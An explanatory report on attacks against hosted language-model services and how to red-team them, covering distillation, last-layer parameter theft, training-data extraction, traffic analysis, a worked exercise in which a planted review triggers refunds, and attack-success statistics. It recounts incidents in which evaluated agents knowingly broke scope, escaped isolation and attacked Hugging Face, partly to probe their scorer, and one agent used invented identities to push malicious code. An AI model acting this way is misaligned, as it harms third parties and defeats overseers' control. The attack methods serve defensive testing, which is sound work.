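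A direct test of how much the copied answers helped would be to train the same model with and without them and compare the results. Only the accused companies could do this with their own models. The number of prompts isn't enough to show how much the answers helped, because a small set of well-chosen reasoning examples may improve a student model more than millions of routine answers.

Michael Kratsios, the White House's head of science policy, argued that distilled models may lose ground as providers get better at stopping distillation, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). But an article in Just Security, a publication on law and national security, argues that providers' technical defences haven't changed the incentives for Chinese companies, so the government has to act.

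### Why one extraction query looks ordinary

In one example Anthropic gives of these prompts, the sender asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and to support its insights with complete reasoning. Any business might send such a request, and the provider can't tell from the text whether the customer will read the answer or train a model on it. Anthropic recognised the campaigns because hundreds of coordinated accounts sent tens of thousands of variations on such prompts, all aimed at the same narrow skill.

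Per-account rate limits do little against this kind of campaign. If an attacker spread 100 million prompts evenly over 20,000 accounts and 90 days, each account would send about 56 prompts a day. Many programmers send more than that, so a limit low enough to stop the attacker would also stop ordinary customers. Rate limits still force the attacker to obtain and maintain thousands of accounts, which costs money and gives the provider more chances to detect the attack.

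Providers therefore look for connections between accounts. Anthropic found that DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of requests at coordinated times. The US agencies recommend watching for new accounts that immediately reach their usage limits, and for subscriptions used far more than one person could manage. They also want providers, cloud companies and resellers to compare their observations, since an attacker can split a campaign across several services.

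Identity checks make it harder to open the accounts, but Lawfare reports that intermediaries serving Chinese users get round them. They create false identity documents and, if that fails, recruit people in low-income countries to pass the checks in person. Their customers include professors, students and hobbyists as well as AI companies, so a provider that finds one of these proxies can't assume that everyone using it is distilling the model. Toner (2026) told the US Senate that AI companies have had mixed success against misuse and have to balance prevention against easy access to their products.

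Hiding the reasoning trace keeps the most useful training material from customers, but an attacker can ask for a substitute. DeepSeek gave Claude finished answers and asked it to imagine and write out the reasoning behind them. This may not match the reasoning Claude would have used, but it can still teach a student model how to work through similar problems. Moonshot also tried to reconstruct Claude's traces. Hiding the traces also prevents honest customers from checking how the model reached its answer.

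A provider can also make the answers less useful for training. Google says it has real-time defences that can make student models worse. The US agencies recommend subtly altering answers to suspected distillers without telling them, for example by giving less detailed reasoning or changing the style. An attacker who knew about the change could switch accounts.

The provider could suspect the wrong customers, since heavy business users and people running benchmarks may look much like distillers. If a detector wrongly flagged one in a thousand of a service's 10 million honest accounts, 10,000 customers would get worse answers without knowing why. The agencies want providers to tell safety researchers about such changes, but a provider would first have to identify the researchers.

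### Recovering part of a model's parameters

Distillation copies what a model can do, but *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) showed that attackers could also recover some of the actual parameters of commercial models. The attack targeted the last layer, which turns the model's internal calculations into a score for each possible next token.

After processing a prompt, the model has a list of numbers called the hidden state, *h*. The length of this list is the model's width. The last layer multiplies *h* by a matrix *W*, which has one row for each token in the model's vocabulary. The result is a list of scores called logits, *z* = *Wh*. A final step turns the logits into probabilities.

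A model may have a width of a few thousand and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. Its 100,000 logits then depend on only a few thousand numbers, which limits the combinations of logits it can produce. The attack uses this limit to find the width.

Suppose that a tiny model has a width of 2 and knows four tokens, whose rows in *W* are (1, 0) for A, (0, 1) for B, (1, 1) for C and (2, −1) for D. To get a token's logit, the model multiplies each number in the row by the matching number in the hidden state and adds the results. Three prompts might give these logits:

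| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden state (secret) | (1, 2) | (3, 1) | (−1, 3) |
| Logit of A | 1 | 3 | −1 |
| Logit of B | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Logit of C | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Logit of D | 0 | 5 | −5 |

The attacker sees only the logits. Each logit for prompt 3 equals twice the corresponding logit for prompt 1, minus the one for prompt 2. Any further prompt would also produce a mixture of the first two columns, because any pair of numbers is a mixture of (1, 2) and (3, 1). The rank of the matrix is the largest number of columns that can be chosen so that none is a mixture of the others. Here it is 2, the same as the model's width.

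Because of rounding errors, no column in a real model's output is an exact mixture of the others. Carlini and colleagues therefore used singular value decomposition (SVD), which breaks a matrix into independent patterns and gives the size of each. For the table of logits, the sizes are about 8.0, 6.3 and 0. Rounding errors would make the last size very small instead of zero. The attacker looks for the point where the sizes drop sharply and counts the patterns before it.

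SVD also recovers *W*, but only up to a linear transformation, so the attacker gets *W* multiplied by an unknown square matrix. In the example, the attacker could use the first two columns of logits in place of *W*, which gives the tokens the rows (1, 3), (2, 1), (3, 4) and (0, 5). These rows differ from the originals, but C's is still the sum of A's and B's, and D's is still twice A's minus B's. A model with these rows and suitably adjusted hidden states would give the same answers as the original, so the attacker can't tell from the answers which rows the original uses.

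Commercial services didn't show customers the full list of logits, but some returned the log probabilities of the five most likely tokens and let customers add a "logit bias", a number that made chosen tokens more or less likely. Carlini and colleagues used the bias to push four new tokens at a time into the top five, alongside a token they kept for comparison. Subtracting the bias gave them the original differences between the logits, and repeating this across the vocabulary let them rebuild the full list.

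Carlini and colleagues tested the attack on five OpenAI models with the company's permission. OpenAI's babbage has a width of 2,048, so the attacker needs a little over 2,048 prompts and, for each prompt, the logits of about as many tokens. At four logits per request, that takes just over a million requests, and finding the width cost about $2. Recovering the whole last layers of babbage and a smaller model, ada, cost less than $20 in total. The researchers also found the widths of two GPT-3.5 models but withheld the figures at OpenAI's request. They estimated that recovering the last layer would cost about $2,000 for one and $8,000 for the other, but didn't do it.

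The attack recovered only one layer, which is not enough to run a copy of the model. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the attack to deeper layers, where the calculations are no longer linear, and no immediate practical use for the layer they had recovered. But the width gives a competitor a clue to the model's total size, which companies often keep secret.

OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces before the researchers published, to prevent the attack or make it more expensive. Carlini and colleagues don't describe the exact changes, but say they resemble the defences they proposed. One proposed defence is to stop customers from using logit bias and log probabilities in the same request, which makes the attack about ten times as expensive. Providers can also remove logit bias altogether or replace it with a list of forbidden tokens, but some developers would lose a useful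 way to control the output. Hiding only the probabilities isn't enough, because an attacker can find a logit by adjusting the bias until the model's chosen token changes.

Rate limits would slow this attack, but not by much if the attacker had many accounts. A million requests at 60 a minute would take about 12 days from one account and three hours from a hundred. A provider might notice the unusual settings more easily than the number of requests, since few customers need to change the bias for thousands of tokens one after another.

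*The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) explains how an attacker can recover the last layer more precisely. Many models rescale their hidden states so that they all lie on a sphere, and the last layer stretches this sphere into an ellipsoid. By fitting the ellipsoid's shape, the attacker can undo the stretching, leaving only a rotation or reflection unknown. The paper also finds that the logits can reveal a bottleneck one layer deeper, where the model squeezes its information into fewer numbers, although this is still far from recovering that layer's parameters.

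### Text the model has memorised

Models can reproduce some of their training text word for word. They do this most often with passages that appear many times in the training data, such as software licences, but may also memorise a person's phone number or email address. The provider can't easily find and delete memorised text, because the model doesn't store it separately.

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2021), in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, generated a large amount of text with OpenAI's GPT-2 and selected passages to which the model assigned unusually high probability. They checked 1,800 of these passages and found that 604 came from the training data, including some that contained people's names and contact details.

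Chat models are harder to attack in this way, because their training teaches them to answer questions instead of continuing documents. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, gave ChatGPT a repetitive task that eventually made it stop behaving like an assistant. It then produced unrelated text, some of it memorised. They confirmed which passages were memorised by finding matches in a huge collection of internet text. With about $200 worth of requests, they recovered more than 10,000 different passages.

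An attacker using this method has little control over which passages come out, and may not be able to tell a real phone number from an invented one. Token probabilities can help, because a model usually assigns higher probabilities to text it has memorised. A provider that hides them therefore makes both this attack and the attack on the last layer harder.

Developers can best prevent memorisation before training, by removing duplicate passages and personal details from the data. After training, the provider can block prompts that cause endless repetition and check answers against text it knows to be sensitive. A company that trains a public chatbot further on its customers' emails should be especially careful, since any visitor could try to extract them.

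### What encrypted traffic reveals

Most chat services stream their answers, sending one or a few tokens at a time. Encryption hides the words but not the length or timing of each message, and longer tokens make longer messages. An internet provider, a government or someone on the same café Wi-Fi can record these patterns without breaking the encryption.

*Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) tested whether traffic patterns reveal the topic of a conversation. The two Microsoft researchers sent 28 models 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal, repeating each version 100 times per model, along with 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They then trained classifiers to recognise the money-laundering conversations from the traffic alone, and tested them on phrasings that weren't in the training data.

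The researchers measured the classifiers' precision (the share of flagged conversations that were about money laundering) and recall (the share of money-laundering conversations that were flagged). On a measure that combines the two, where 100% is perfect, the best classifier scored above 97% for 17 of the 28 models, between 82% and 84% for Google's Gemini models, and between 71% and 78% for Amazon's Nova models.

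Sensitive conversations are much rarer in real traffic than they were in this test. McDonald and Bar Or therefore estimated how well the attack would work with 10,000 unrelated conversations for each one about money laundering. For 17 models, they projected that an eavesdropper could find a fifth of the money-laundering conversations without any false alarms.

The test behind that projection was too small to show whether false alarms are rare enough for mass surveillance. For four of those models, the projected precision falls from 100% to 10.5% when the eavesdropper tries to find half the target conversations instead of a fifth. A single false alarm among about 2,300 unrelated conversations would produce this drop, because that rate gives 4.3 false alarms per 10,000 unrelated conversations for every 0.5 correct detections. McDonald and Bar Or also advise caution, though they found that the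 attack improves with more training data.

The eavesdropper has to choose a topic in advance and collect examples of traffic from the same model. The test covered only one topic and used only single questions. Longer conversations might reveal more, but the varied traffic of a real network might make the attack less accurate.

The researchers tested three defences on GPT-4o-mini, against which the attack worked unusually well even with defences in place.

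| Defence | Score without it | Score with it | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Padding each message with text of random length | 97.5% | 92.9% | Messages are longer |
| Sending five tokens at a time | 98.2% | 94.8% | The answer appears less smoothly |
| Adding fake messages | 98.1% | 93.3% | Two to three times as much traffic |

Padding hides the length of each token but leaves the timing visible, which helps explain why the classifier still did well. But McDonald and Bar Or think padding probably makes the attack impractical with current techniques. Sending five tokens at a time removed most of the risk for most of the other models they tested.

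They began warning providers in June 2025 and collected all their results before the providers made changes. OpenAI and xAI fixed the problem in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. OpenAI and Microsoft chose padding, which the internet company Cloudflare had already adopted after researchers used token lengths to reconstruct parts of answers. Some providers declined to make changes, and others never replied. A developer who uses one of those services can turn off streaming. This leaves an eavesdropper with little more than the answer's total length and timing, but users have to wait for the whole answer.

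## Planning and running a penetration test or red-team exercise

A company can find out whether these attacks would work on its own service by paying people to try them. The names for such tests overlap, so a buyer needs to know what each one is meant to establish. The durations below are typical, but contracts vary widely.

| | Penetration test | Security red-team exercise | AI red-teaming |
|---|---|---|---|
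| Question | Which weaknesses in this system could an attacker exploit? | Could a particular adversary reach a particular goal, and would the defenders notice? | What can people get this model or application to do that it shouldn't? |
| Scope | A listed set of machines, programs and accounts | The organisation and often its staff, apart from agreed exclusions | A model, or an application with its filters, documents and tools |
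| Testers' knowledge | Anything from a web address to the full source code | Usually what an outsider could discover | Often extensive, since developers may share system prompts or switch off filters |
| Duration | One to a few weeks | Several weeks to several months | Hours for an automated run, weeks for expert testing |
| Output | A list of proven weaknesses and suggested repairs | An account of the route taken and what the defenders saw | Examples of failures, often with success rates |

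A company that has never tested its gateway will usually learn more from a penetration test than from a red-team exercise. A red team needs only one route to its goal, so it may leave many other weaknesses unreported.

### Whether AI red-teaming is a branch of cyber red-teaming

*From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI red-teaming is a specialised form of cyber red-teaming. It draws on a review of 99 papers about AI red teams and 69 about cyber red teams. None of the AI papers described planning an engagement with the system's owner, scanning for weaknesses or breaking into ordinary software, and no cyber paper described an attack on an AI component.

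Real attackers use whichever route is easiest, so a team that tests only the model or only the software doesn't imitate them. The EchoLeak attack, for example, needed both a model that followed planted instructions and a web service that would carry the data out. Sinha and colleagues add that extending security teams' existing rules of engagement, procedures for disclosing flaws and well-maintained tools would be cheaper than building new ones.

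CISA took a similar position in 2024. In *AI Red Teaming*, Spring and Bawa treated AI red teaming as part of ordinary software testing. They argued that AI is not unusual in being able to endanger people or behave unpredictably, and cited the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine from the 1980s. Its software performed some operations in the wrong order, an error that was hard to reproduce and led to several deaths. By then, CISA had begun to receive requests for penetration tests of language models.

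The comparison with the Therac-25 shows that unpredictable failures are an old problem. Programmers can usually correct an error in ordinary software once they find it, but many weaknesses in AI models have no known fix, as Sinha and colleagues acknowledge. They point out that security teams have faced this before, for example with Spectre, a family of processor flaws that manufacturers can only partly patch.

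People on the other side of the debate want separate centres for disclosing AI flaws and separate reward programmes. They also worry that security procedures would impose the wrong structure on a field that is still changing quickly. Some of the best evidence that AI red-teaming needs different skills comes from Microsoft's AI red team. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) report that they needed outside specialists to judge some answers about medicine, hacking and weapons. They also worked with psychologists, sociologists and doctors on how to test a chatbot's replies to people in distress. A security tester may not know whether such a reply would make a suicidal person safer.

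The case for merging red-teaming and penetration testing is stronger for the attacks covered here, which combine weaknesses in models and software, than for harm to ordinary users, where there may be no adversary to imitate. A security team can organise tests for that kind of harm, but it needs other people to judge the results.

### Threat model, scope and rules

Suppose the shop hires testers for its customer-service assistant. The assistant reaches a commercial model through a gateway on a rented cloud server. It searches orders, policies and product reviews, and can refund up to $100 without a person's approval. This exercise and its results are invented.

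The testers begin with a threat model, a description of who might attack, how, and to what end. Bullwinkel and colleagues advise starting from the possible harm and working backwards. Their own threat model has five parts, which the shop might fill in like this:

| Part | The shop's entry |
|---|---|
| System | The assistant, its document search and its refund tool |
| Actor | A fraudster with an ordinary customer account |
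| Tactics, techniques and procedures | Plant an instruction in a product review and wait for the assistant to read it |
| Weakness | The model follows the review, and the refund tool trusts the model |
| Impact | The shop refunds goods that the fraudster keeps |

Microsoft's "actor" can also be an innocent user who triggers a failure by accident. The shop writes a second threat model for an intruder who wants the provider keys in the gateway. The testers then rank the threats by the value at stake and the chance that somebody would try. They can also drop attacks that require capabilities the model lacks. A small model may not be able to decode instructions hidden in an encoding such as base64, so testing it with such instructions would waste time.

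Next, the shop and the testers agree on the scope, which includes the public chat page, the gateway, the document search and the refund tool. It excludes the payment company, the model maker's computers and real customers' accounts. The testers do most of the work on a copy of the system with invented customers and a payment account that moves no money. A copy can differ from the live one, so they also plan a few harmless checks on the live service, such as confirming that it runs the same gateway version.

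The rules of engagement turn the scope into instructions. The shop's rules might include these:

- The testers work on agreed dates and from listed network addresses, so that the shop can tell their traffic from a real attack.
- They use a separate provider key with a cap of $500 a day.
- If they see a real customer's data, they stop, note where they found it and keep no copy.
- They stop any load test as soon as the assistant's response time doubles.
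- Each side names someone who can halt the exercise at any hour.

Sinha and colleagues would also settle the legal protections, who reports flaws to other companies, and when the testers may publish. In their scheme, the organisation being tested must also say what it wants from the exercise, protect testers who act in good faith, and keep them informed about any disclosure it handles.

### Reconnaissance, attack and proof

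During reconnaissance, the testers collect what an outsider could learn. They search public code for the shop's keys, identify the gateway's version and ask the assistant what it can do, which may reveal the names of its tools. In one Microsoft operation, testers used prompt injections in a less common language to discover an application's internal functions. They then planted text that led the model to write a script calling those functions, and ran the script to extract private user data.

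Testers begin the attack stage with simple methods. Bullwinkel and colleagues find that these often work as well as attacks computed from the model's parameters, which outsiders to a commercial service can't normally see. At the shop, the testers post a review containing an instruction to refund one of their own orders. A colleague then uses another test account to ask the assistant an innocent question about the product. In 40 tries, the assistant issues the refund six times.

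Another tester logs in with a junior employee's account and opens the gateway's monitoring page. The gateway is outdated and has been copying provider keys into its logs, so the tester can read a key.

Testers should do only what is needed to convince the owner that a weakness is real. The refund needs no further proof, because the test payment account recorded it. The tester sends one short request to confirm that the key works, then stops. Using the key to read other files or run up a bill would add risk without giving the shop much more information.

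A language model may answer the same prompt differently each time, so the testers save the full conversation, the date, the model version, the settings and the number of failed attempts. If the provider later replaces the model, the shop will still know which version the result applied to.

### Severity, report, repair and retest

Severity ratings combine how much damage an attack could do with how easy it is to carry out. The refund attack worked in only 15% of tries, but the review stays on the page. If each question about the product gives the attack an independent 15% chance, it has about a 96% chance (1 − 0.85²⁰) of succeeding at least once in 20 questions. The testers rate it high because the fraudster can also repeat the scheme with other orders. They rate the exposed key critical because a thief could use it immediately.

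The report gives each finding's steps, evidence, severity and suggested repair. Sinha and colleagues recommend separating a general class of weakness from each specific way of exploiting it. Here, the class is that the model sometimes follows instructions in reviews, and the specific case is that a review can trigger a refund. The shop can completely prevent reviews from triggering refunds while the model still sometimes follows instructions in them. Marking the whole finding "fixed" would then mislead anyone connecting another tool to the model into thinking it no longer follows those instructions.

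At Microsoft, the red team only identifies risks, and the product teams develop the fixes. This lets the testers concentrate on attacks, although the product teams may need their help to understand a finding. The shop's developers change the refund tool so that it takes the customer's identity from the login and refunds only that customer's orders. They also update the gateway, replace the exposed key, and remove old keys from the logs.

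For the retest, the testers call the refund tool directly with another customer's order number, and they check that honest customers can still get refunds. Ordinary code makes the refund decision, so a few well-chosen tests can confirm the repair. If the developers had instead added a filter for suspicious reviews, the testers would have needed to try many new wordings of the attack, and a clean result would have proved less.

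Bullwinkel and colleagues describe repeated rounds of attack and repair, which Microsoft used on its Phi-3 models, and warn that a repair can introduce new risks. The shop should therefore test again when it changes the model, adds a tool or connects a new source of documents. (NIST's CA-8 leaves the organisation to set how often it tests.)

### Matching tests to attacks

The shop's exercise covered two threats. The table lists a suggested safe test for each of the main attacks on a hosted service. Testers can use marked data and harmless actions in place of real ones, which makes a successful attack easy to recognise and limits the damage.

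| Attack | Test | Evidence of weakness | Likely repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key theft | Use a low-budget test key from an unfamiliar network | The key works and nobody notices | Short-lived credentials, network limits, spending caps and alerts |
| Break-in through the gateway | Check for known flaws and log in with few permissions | The tester can read provider keys or other users' requests | Updates, a private network, keys kept out of logs |
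| Poisoned package | Offer a harmless altered package in a private test registry | The build system installs it unchecked | Lock files and a delay before accepting new versions |
| Server-side request forgery | Give the page fetcher an address that leads to a marked internal page | The internal page receives a request | Checks on every connection, an isolated fetcher |
| Resource exhaustion | Slowly increase the length and number of requests on a copy | Other users have to wait, or spending passes its cap | Token, step and time limits for each user |
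| Jailbreak | Reword forbidden requests over one or several messages | The answer gives useful forbidden help | Better filters or a more resistant model |
| Indirect prompt injection | Plant an instruction to take a harmless, marked action | The assistant takes the action | Fewer permissions after reading outside text, approval in software |
| Leak between customers | Ask one test account for a marked record belonging to another | The record appears in the answer | Permission checks before the search returns documents |
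| Model extraction | Spread similar requests across several test accounts | No alert connects the accounts | Detection of linked accounts, less detailed outputs |
| Traffic analysis | Record encrypted test conversations and try to classify them | The classifier recognises the topic | Padding, larger groups of tokens, or no streaming |

The shop can test its own gateway and refund tool, but detecting extraction across accounts is mainly the model maker's responsibility.

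### What Microsoft found in 100 products

Microsoft set up its AI red team in 2018. By October 2024, the team had tested over 100 products, both models and complete applications, in more than 80 operations. Two of its published cases involve very different weaknesses.

The first product was a model that accepts images as well as text. It usually refused typed requests for help with something illegal, but it often complied when testers placed the malicious instructions as text on top of an image. The model had not received enough safety training for images. A test that used only typed requests would have made it seem much safer than it was.

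The second product was a video-processing application that used an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common video program. That version allowed server-side request forgery, so a tester could upload a specially prepared video file and make the service contact internal resources. The developers updated FFmpeg and moved it into an isolated environment without network access. The weakness did not involve the generative model, so a team that sent only prompts would have missed it.

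Bullwinkel and colleagues conclude that testers should look at what a system can do and where people use it. The same model carries much less risk when it helps to write stories than when it summarises patients' records. They also distinguish red-teaming from benchmarks, which make models easy to compare by putting the same questions to each, but measure harms that somebody has already defined. Existing tests didn't cover whether a language model could run a telephone scam by itself, so Microsoft's team connected one to speech software to find out.

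Like David C, Bullwinkel and colleagues advise developers to plan for attacks that succeed. They don't expect anyone to finish securing AI systems, and they aim to make attacks cost more than attackers would gain from them.

Microsoft's staff drew these lessons from testing mostly Microsoft products, and the study's few selected cases can't show how common each weakness is. The study also predates most of the agents now in use. But later attacks support its advice to test the whole system. For example, the agent that attacked Perplexity in 2026 also tried server-side request forgery.

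### What testing tools automate

PyRIT, Microsoft's open-source framework for AI red-teaming, automates much of the repetitive work. A tester chooses a goal, and PyRIT can supply starting prompts, rewrite them in other forms or encodings, send them to the target and score the answers. It can also repeat an attack many times to estimate its success rate, and use one model to attack another.

Purpura and colleagues describe the loop that many automated attackers use. One model writes an attack, the target responds, and a second model judges the response. The first model uses that judgement to revise the attack and tries again. Some tools hold a longer conversation, starting with innocent questions and moving gradually towards the forbidden request.

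garak, an open-source tool maintained by the chip company Nvidia, is closer to a vulnerability scanner. It sends a model large sets of prepared attacks, called probes, and uses detectors to look for signs of failure in the answers. This suits a check that a company wants to repeat after every update. PyRIT suits a tester who wants to build an attack for a particular application.

Either kind of tool can score answers wrongly. A list of forbidden words needs little computing power and is easy to adjust, but it may flag a refusal that repeats the words of the request or miss a harmful answer that is phrased differently. A trained classifier handles varied wording better but needs suitable examples. A language model can judge answers without special training, though Bullwinkel and colleagues found this less reliable in specialised fields. Testers should read a sample of the results, including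 apparent failures, before they report a rate.

In 2025, Sinha and colleagues criticised the available AI red-teaming tools as mostly research code that nobody regularly maintained and that did not cover the software around the model, while cyber red teams had collections such as Kali Linux. Frameworks such as Cairn now combine both kinds of tool, and criminals also use them. Testers still have to decide which harm matters most to the shop and recognise that its refund tool should have checked the customer's login, because no tool can make those judgements for them.

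### Who may authorise a test

A company can give permission only for systems it controls. The shop can authorise tests of its own assistant, documents and refund tool. But it rents the server from a cloud host and the model from another company, and its contracts with them limit what its testers may do.

Large cloud hosts generally publish rules that let customers test their own rented resources but usually forbid flooding attacks and attempts to reach other customers or the host's internal systems. Suppose the shop's testers find a request forgery flaw and use it to obtain a temporary cloud credential. They can show that the credential opens the shop's own storage. If it also seems to open something belonging to the host, they should stop and report it, because the shop can't give them permission to look.

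To see whether the assistant resists jailbreaks, the testers have to send requests that the model maker forbids. The maker may suspend the account used for the tests, which would take the live assistant offline if it uses the same account. The shop should read the maker's terms, get written permission where they don't clearly allow the test, and use a separate account. Permission to test the shop's assistant with a few hundred jailbreaks wouldn't cover an attempt to extract the model.

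The same reasoning applies to every other company involved. A planted email may pass through an outside mail service, and a refund may reach a payment company. Testers can often replace these services with dummies so that they don't need more permissions. If they use the real services, the rules of engagement should list which companies have agreed and what each has agreed to.

### Bug bounties and safe harbour

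Researchers who haven't been hired to test a system can sometimes do so under a bug bounty, a standing offer to pay for reports of flaws. The offer covers only the systems and kinds of flaw it lists. Traditional programmes concentrate on flaws in software, such as a way to read another customer's data. They often exclude jailbreaks, so several AI companies have run separate programmes for those. A bounty for a company's website doesn't necessarily permit attacks on its models.

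A legal safe harbour is a company's promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow its rules. It can determine whether a test is authorised or a possible offence under computer-misuse laws. But the promise doesn't bind a cloud host, another customer or a public prosecutor, and it may not stop the company from closing the researcher's account. In 2022 the US Justice Department told its prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the main federal hacking law. That policy didn't change the law, and it doesn't prevent private lawsuits.

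Sinha and colleagues report that the usage policies of leading AI providers often fail to protect good-faith security research. They want companies to protect this research and let researchers publish their findings after a period for repairs. Researchers should stay within the agreed limits and report flaws privately first.

Other companies may need to hear about a flaw too. OpenAI fixed the training-data weakness that Nasr and colleagues reported in ChatGPT, but Google later released models with the same weakness. Sinha and colleagues think better coordination might have prevented this. A flaw in a model can be harder to disclose than a flaw in a program, because similar models may share it and their makers may all lack a complete fix.

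### How OpenAI's test reached Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Hugging Face had not agreed to any test. The main independent account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which the AI evaluator METR produced with a researcher from Redwood Research.

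OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym. Each agent had to exploit one specified flaw in a piece of software and retrieve a secret text, or "flag", as proof. From July 7, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, many of which ran for days. It meant to keep them off the internet and isolated from one another.

About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, which began in earnest on July 11. Hugging Face detected an intruder and cut off its access, but didn't know where it came from. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, said that the intruder had reached some internal datasets and several service credentials. The company found no tampering with public models and reported the attack to law enforcement. On July 20, OpenAI connected the attack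 to its own evaluation.

The agents' instructions limited them to the specified flaw. Many recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was out of scope. One noted that attacking outside infrastructure was "outside intended scope", then decided to continue because the task was impossible and other agents were doing it. A few declined to take part. METR found no case in which an agent tried to alert a human, and only three to six in which one considered it.

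A badly designed test added to the problem, because an agent with an impossible task and a large budget had little to do except look for another way to pass. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30 to 40% of the target programs can't be exploited through the specified flaw. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models. These made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another.

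Many of the agents already had the correct flag. They believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained it, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

METR's evidence is unusually detailed but has limits. Its staff had about 1,300 transcripts, most very long, and relied heavily on AI agents to read them. OpenAI set the dates under investigation and could remove non-public information from the report. METR didn't assess OpenAI's safeguards, so what is known about them comes from OpenAI.

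In late May, a team at OpenAI noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. The people who handled a related security problem in early July didn't know how serious that activity was, and they approved new evaluations after fixing part of the problem. OpenAI monitored the reasoning of many models in training, but not in these evaluations. It says its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be generous, because OpenAI improved the monitors using what it learned from the incident.

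OpenAI now requires such monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in training or evaluations. It has also begun to isolate test machines more strictly. If responders can't show within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

The UK AI Security Institute had a smaller incident the same month. The institute's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise, ten of which included unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to press for its approval. A human maintainer rejected the code. The institute found no resulting harm.

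The institute had deliberately given these agents internet access, so they hadn't broken out. It had not told them to avoid real people, and it had no real-time monitoring designed for the exercise. Its general security monitoring detected unusual traffic, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. The institute now plans to justify internet access for each evaluation and to check that agents can solve their tasks in the intended way.

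Clearer instructions might have helped the British institute, but OpenAI's agents went beyond the instructions they had. A human tester who ignores the rules of engagement can lose a job or face prosecution, and nothing comparable restrains an agent. A company that uses agents for a penetration test should therefore enforce the scope outside the agent, with a network that can reach only the listed systems, limits on time and spending, and a person who watches the run and can stop it.

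## What test results prove and what they miss

Testers often report an attack success rate, which they calculate in one of two ways. The rate per attempt is the share of all attempts that succeed. The rate per goal is the share of goals, such as getting a refund or reading another customer's record, that testers reach at least once within a stated number of attempts.

Suppose testers try to reach ten goals with the shop's assistant, make 100 tries at each, and succeed 20 times in total. The success rate per attempt is 2%. The success rate per goal could be 20%, if all the successes came from two goals, or 100%, if the testers reached every goal twice.

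In practice, the success rate per attempt can be far lower than the success rate over repeated attempts. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) studied Crucible, a website where people practise attacking language models. Only 1.97% of attempts succeeded, but users eventually solved 48.79% of the challenges they tried.

The choice of rate can also change which defence looks better. *Depth, Not Breadth* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested SAGE, a defence that makes a model assess each request before answering it. On Google's small Gemma-2-9B model, SAGE stopped 99.8% of individual attempts, while a separate filter stopped 95.6%. But with 100 tries at each of 100 harmful requests, an attacker got past SAGE on 12 requests and past the filter on 10. With SAGE, the model reassesses the request each time it generates an answer, so a persistent attacker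 can keep trying until it makes a mistake.

### How repeated tries add up

If each try succeeds with probability *p* and no try affects another, all *n* tries fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of at least one success is therefore 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. An attack that works 1% of the time has a 63% chance of working at least once in 100 tries.

| Chance per try | 10 tries | 100 tries | 1,000 tries |
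|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 5% | 40% | 99% | Over 99.9% |

A success rate per goal therefore means little without the number of tries. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Huang and colleagues, who reported a success rate of 89% for their own jailbreak method and 31% for a rival. Huang's team generated 392 answers to each request with their own method and judged the most promising one, but generated only one answer per request with the rival method. With 392 tries, even a request that succeeds on 1% of tries has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once.

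Chouldechova and colleagues sent the model Llama 2 7B Chat each harmful request 50 times, without a jailbreak and at a setting that makes answers highly random. They got at least one harmful answer to 83% of the requests. The best jailbreak in an earlier comparison had scored 88% on that model, though with a different judge. Some of a jailbreak's apparent success may therefore come from repetition.

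### What a test with no successes shows

If testers make 300 independent tries and none succeeds, the true success rate may still be above zero. An attack that works 1% of the time would fail 300 times in a row about 5% of the time. The testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. A convenient approximation for this upper limit is 3 divided by the number of tries. (Zhang and colleagues give 3.6% for 100 failures instead of 3%, because they use a two-sided interval, which is more cautious here.)

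An attack with a success rate at the 1% limit would still probably work at least once in 100 tries. The Decoder reported that attacks on Claude Opus 5 failed in all 129 of Anthropic's browser scenarios. If those scenarios were a random sample of similar situations, attacks could still work in up to 2.3% of such situations.

The calculation also depends on what counts as a separate try. Suppose the testers tried each of 30 goals ten times, and each goal is either always or never reachable. The 300 tries then give only 30 independent results, and the upper limit rises to about 9.5% of goals.

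### When tries are not independent

Results for real models often differ from the formula's predictions. According to The Decoder, attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. Starting from 4.7%, the formula predicts 38% for ten attempts and 99% for 100.

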